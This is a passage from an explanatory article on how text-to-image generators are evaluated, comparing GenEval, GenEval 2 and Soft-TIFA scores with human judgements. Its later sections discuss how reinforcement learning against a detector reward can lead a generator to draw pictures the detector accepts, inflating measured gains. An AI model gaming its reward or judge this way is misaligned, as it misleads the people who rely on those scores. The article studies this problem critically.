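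A strong early penalty may conflict with the purpose of training on prompt constraints, because the early steps also determine the layout. Most of what Stable Diffusion learned about difficult prompts from Flow-GRPO took effect in the first 8 of 40 steps. The penalty could preserve a variety of compositions but make it harder for the model to learn where to place the objects in a prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues used only preference rewards, so their experiments do not show how much harder it would be.

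## Do the benchmark scores agree with what people see?

Researchers usually measure the gains from reinforcement learning with automatic evaluators, most often GenEval. GenEval still uses the same detector and colour classifier as in 2023, although image generators have changed since then. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GenEval's scores still match human judgements, using pictures from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025.

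Each generator made one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six generators also made one from a longer, rewritten version of each prompt. Three people answered two yes-or-no questions about every picture: whether it matched the prompt, and whether the objects were well formed. The researchers included the second question to help people keep the two issues apart, and used only the answers to the first. All three people agreed on 85% of the pictures, and the majority decided the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed with the original prompts, with differences calculated before rounding.

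| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

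GenEval's score for Gemini was 17.7 points too low, while many papers report gains of only two or three points over earlier models. The errors also change the ranking. GenEval ranks Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, but people passed more of Gemini's pictures than any other generator's.

### Why a fixed judge falls behind

Kamath's group calls the growing gap benchmark drift and attributes it to a change in what generated pictures look like. But simple arithmetic can also produce a growing gap. If a share $h$ of a generator's pictures is correct, and the judge passes a share $a$ of the correct pictures and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

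$$\text{score} = a\,h + b\,(1-h).$$

Suppose GenEval passes 86% of correct pictures and 14% of wrong ones, whichever generator made them. A generator that gets 42.5% of its pictures right then scores 44.6%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. One that gets 93% right scores only 81.0%, because so few of its pictures are wrong that GenEval's mistaken passes no longer offset its mistaken failures. With these illustrative rates, this calculation comes within two points of GenEval's actual score for six of the eight generators. Much of the gap could therefore have appeared even if GenEval's accuracy on individual pictures had not changed.

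The formula fits FLUX.1-dev and Gemini less well, overestimating their scores by about four and six points. This suggests that the detector has more trouble with their pictures. The detector learned from COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, it recognizes the table in a picture by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labels the table in a picture by Bagel a bench.

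GenEval also leaves little room to distinguish between the best models. With the rewritten prompts, people marked between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from each of the last four generators in the table as correct.

### Correct pictures that GenEval rejects

Unusual colours cause some of the errors. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector often rejects correct pictures of a green hot dog, which the paper attributes to the weak association between hot dogs and green. It also reports that the detector can miscount objects that partly hide each other. The paper gives examples but no error rate.

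*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often GenEval fails pictures it should pass. EPIC improves a picture without reinforcement learning. It checks each requirement separately, then edits the picture or draws a new one until every check passes or the budget runs out. GenEval failed 227 of EPIC's final pictures. GPT-5.5 then reviewed those 227 and accepted 190.

| Type of prompt | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
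|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

In one case, the detector found no carrot in a picture of a blue carrot. In another, it counted two apples where GPT-5.5 accepted three.

The audit covered only the pictures GenEval had failed, so the 84% is not its overall error rate. If GPT-5.5 was right and all of GenEval's passes were correct, 2,175 of the usual 2,212 pictures were correct, and GenEval wrongly failed 190 of those, or about 9%. But GPT-5.5 is also a model and may be too lenient, and an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. The human study is stronger evidence because people also judged the pictures GenEval had passed.

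### GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts built from 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO. The prompts also use 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), the numbers two to seven, and nine relations, including "behind" and verbs such as "chasing". Each object, attribute, number and relation counts as one element, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Prompts have three to ten elements, with 100 prompts of each length.

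People judged pictures for half the benchmark by ticking each element a picture got right. The table gives their results for the original prompts, along with the scores from Soft-TIFA, the benchmark's automatic judge.

| Generator | Elements correct, people | Whole prompt correct, people | Whole prompt, Soft-TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
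| Bagel | 71.7 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

Gemini got 84.4% of the elements right but only 31.0% of the whole prompts. If its errors were independent, it would get about 36% of prompts of these lengths right, so most of the difficulty comes from needing every element to be correct. The best result in the human study was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. Relations and counts were the hardest to get right. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60%.

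Some newer models have no human scores yet. Mun's group measured Soft-TIFA scores of 42.1 for FLUX.2-dev and 34.2 for the smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B. EPIC raised the smaller model's score to 71.5, using an average of 13.6 generated or edited pictures per prompt.

That large gain did not clearly carry over to other prompts. Mun and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers to compare pictures made from the more varied prompts of DrawBench. The volunteers judged EPIC's pictures a better match to the prompt than single pictures from FLUX.2-Klein-9B 54.1% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The difference was not statistically significant.

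### How Soft-TIFA combines separate checks

Soft-TIFA turns each element of the prompt into a question and puts it to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. TIFA has a language model write its questions, which can leave out parts of a long prompt. Soft-TIFA uses templates, so it covers every element. It also records the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the right answer, instead of only marking the answer right or wrong. With $n$ elements, the score for the whole prompt is the geometric mean:

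$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose a picture shows the four white bicycles in front of two plastic cows instead of three. If Qwen3-VL-8B gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 for the number of cows and 0.98 for each of the other six elements, the ordinary average is 0.85 and the geometric mean is 0.64. The mistake lowers the geometric mean more, but the picture still gets most of the credit despite breaking the prompt. In a prompt with only three elements, the same mistake would lower the geometric mean to 0.36.

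Partial credit is probably one reason Soft-TIFA scored every generator higher than people did, by 13.6 points in Gemini's case. A Soft-TIFA score of 44.6 therefore doesn't mean 44.6% of the pictures were correct.

Soft-TIFA ranks pictures better than VQAScore and TIFA do. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong picture, it scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA using the same vision-language model. Its main weakness is verbs, which it scores more strictly than people do.

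Judges based on vision-language models can drift too. Kamath's group ran VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version's scores matched human ratings well for generators older than that version, but less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human ratings fell less, possibly because the answer to a question about one element depends less on the rest of the picture. The researchers warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period.

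Using a stronger commercial model as the judge can make results hard to reproduce. Ye's group replaced GenEval with GenEval++, which has 280 prompts that are more complex than GenEval's and uses GPT-4.1 to check each picture against a list. Kamath and colleagues advise against closed models as judges for this reason, since companies can change or withdraw them.

### When the reward is also the judge

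Drift happens by accident, but reinforcement learning directly favours pictures that the reward's detector accepts. In the formula above, training can raise the score by increasing $h$, the share of correct pictures. It can also increase $a$, by drawing correct pictures in a form that is easier to detect, or $b$, by drawing wrong pictures that the detector accepts. Only an increase in $h$ means the generator follows prompts better.

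This makes comparisons with untrained models unreliable. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 on GenEval after Flow-GRPO, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. Gemini scored only 0.75 although people passed 93% of its pictures, so GPT-4o's score may also be too low. Kamath's group tested neither GPT-4o nor the Flow-GRPO model.

Bhatnagar found that Flow-GRPO's reward code gives the detector pictures with the red and blue channels swapped. With the swap, the base model scores 0.651 and the trained model 0.933. With GenEval's official code, which loads the colours correctly, they score 0.680 and 0.935. The swap lowers the base model's score by about 0.03 and the trained model's by only 0.002, so it makes the gain from training look slightly larger.

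### Errors in opposite directions

Bhatnagar's comparison of training against best-of-16 shows how much the choice of judge can matter. People labelled one picture from each method for all 398 prompts, and then two automatic judges scored the same pictures. One followed GenEval's rules but used a different object detector, OWLv2. The other was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each prompt. The table gives percentages.

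| | People | Detector judge | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct best-of-16 pictures passed | – | 78.9 | 95.0 |
| Correct trained pictures passed | – | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Wrong best-of-16 pictures passed | – | 13.6 | 34.7 |
| Wrong trained pictures passed | – | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| Score, best-of-16 | 70.4 | 59.5 | 77.1 |
| Score, trained model | 75.9 | 70.4 | 76.6 |

The detector judge rejects more of the correct pictures from best-of-16 than from the trained model, which roughly doubles the trained model's lead over best-of-16. The vision-language judge accepts correct pictures from both at the same rate, but it also accepts many more of the wrong pictures from best-of-16 than from the trained model. Those mistakes add about 10 points to the best-of-16 score and 4.5 to the trained model's, which is enough to erase the lead.

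A second human check with newly drawn pictures showed the same pattern. On average across the two checks, the detector judge overstated the trained model's lead by 4.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.4), and the vision-language judge understated it by 8.0 points (4.6 to 11.6).

Most of the detector judge's bias comes from colours. On prompts that mention a colour, it passed 81.8% of the trained model's correct pictures but 60.7% of the correct best-of-16 pictures. On other prompts, the difference was about five points. The judge used the same CLIP colour classifier as the training reward, so Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with SigLIP, a similar network trained separately. The difference on colour prompts was still 20.6 points in the first check and 12.6 in the second. The trained model may therefore have learned to draw colours that are easy for this kind of classifier to recognize, not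 just for CLIP, but Bhatnagar did not test this explanation.

GenEval has the same bias. On the 258 prompts with objects from its vocabulary, the official code and the training reward passed 56% to 70% of the correct best-of-16 pictures, but 81% to 86% of the correct pictures made after training.

The vision-language judge's errors come from how best-of-16 works. The model that picks the best of the 16 pictures is also a vision-language model, and a wrong picture usually wins only if that model misses the mistake. Another vision-language model is then likely to miss it too. Using a different or larger judge did not solve this. Idefics3-8B, from another developer, passed 32.2% of the wrong best-of-16 pictures and 17.7% of the wrong pictures from the trained generator. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, passed 33.1% and 14.6%.

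### Which gains hold up when people judge?

A sound evaluation needs a judge that works differently from both the reward and the picker. Combining two flawed judges is not enough. Bhatnagar counted a picture as correct only if both automatic judges passed it. Few wrong pictures got through, but the detector judge's bias remained, and the trained model's lead was still about twice as large as the lead people saw.

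People therefore need to check some of the pictures, including the ones the picker selected, because a judge that is accurate on random pictures can still fail on selected ones. They also need written rules for unclear cases. Bhatnagar's labellers at first disagreed about whether a cut watermelon was pink, and later agreed to judge its colour by the flesh when the flesh filled most of the visible fruit. In the first human check, two labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures. They didn't know which model had made each picture, and when one of them guessed for 48 pictures, 20 guesses were right.

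Each type of constraint should also have its own score, because one average can hide very different errors. For the next table, people judged one picture from the base model and one from the trained model. The automatic scores average over 32 pictures per prompt, and a picture passes only if both judges pass it.

| Type of prompt | Base, automatic | Trained, automatic | Base, people | Trained, people |
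|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (79 prompts) | 16.1 | 78.0 | 26.6 | 92.4 |
| No position (319 prompts) | 47.5 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 75.9 |
| All 398 prompts | 41.2 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 79.1 |

People saw a gain of 66 points on position, compared with the 62 that the automatic judges measured. On the other prompts, people saw a gain of 10 points where the automatic judges measured 18. Training therefore makes the model follow these prompts better, but the automatic scores overstate the gain.

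The gain in attribute binding is the most doubtful. On prompts with three coloured objects, the automatic score rose from 15.1% to 46.0%. But people passed 72% of the best-of-16 pictures for these prompts, while the automatic judges passed only 28% of them. The base model was evidently much better at binding colours than its automatic score indicated, so it had less room to improve. People also judged one base-model picture for each of these prompts, but Bhatnagar separates those results only by whether the prompt specifies a position, so the size of the real gain is unclear.

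The evidence for counting one kind of object is better but incomplete. Bhatnagar included 26 counting prompts with objects that GenEval's detector cannot recognize. The automatic score on these prompts rose from 48% to 92% after training, and people passed the trained model's picture for all 26 in the first check and for 25 in the second. The published human results for single base-model pictures do not report these prompts separately.

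The gain in text rendering also appears when a different model scores the pictures. Flow-GRPO's text model was trained on a text reader's scores, but Bhatnagar tested it with Qwen3-VL-8B, which transcribed each picture without being given the requested words. The share of pictures scored as correct rose from 32.8% to 57.5%. In a hand check of 60 pictures, 81% of those that Qwen3-VL-8B passed were correct, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

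APT's gain on GenEval was smaller, from 0.68 to 0.76 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and was also measured by a different judge from the one that supplied the training reward. GPT-4.1-mini graded the training pictures, so the model was not directly rewarded for pictures that suit GenEval's detector.
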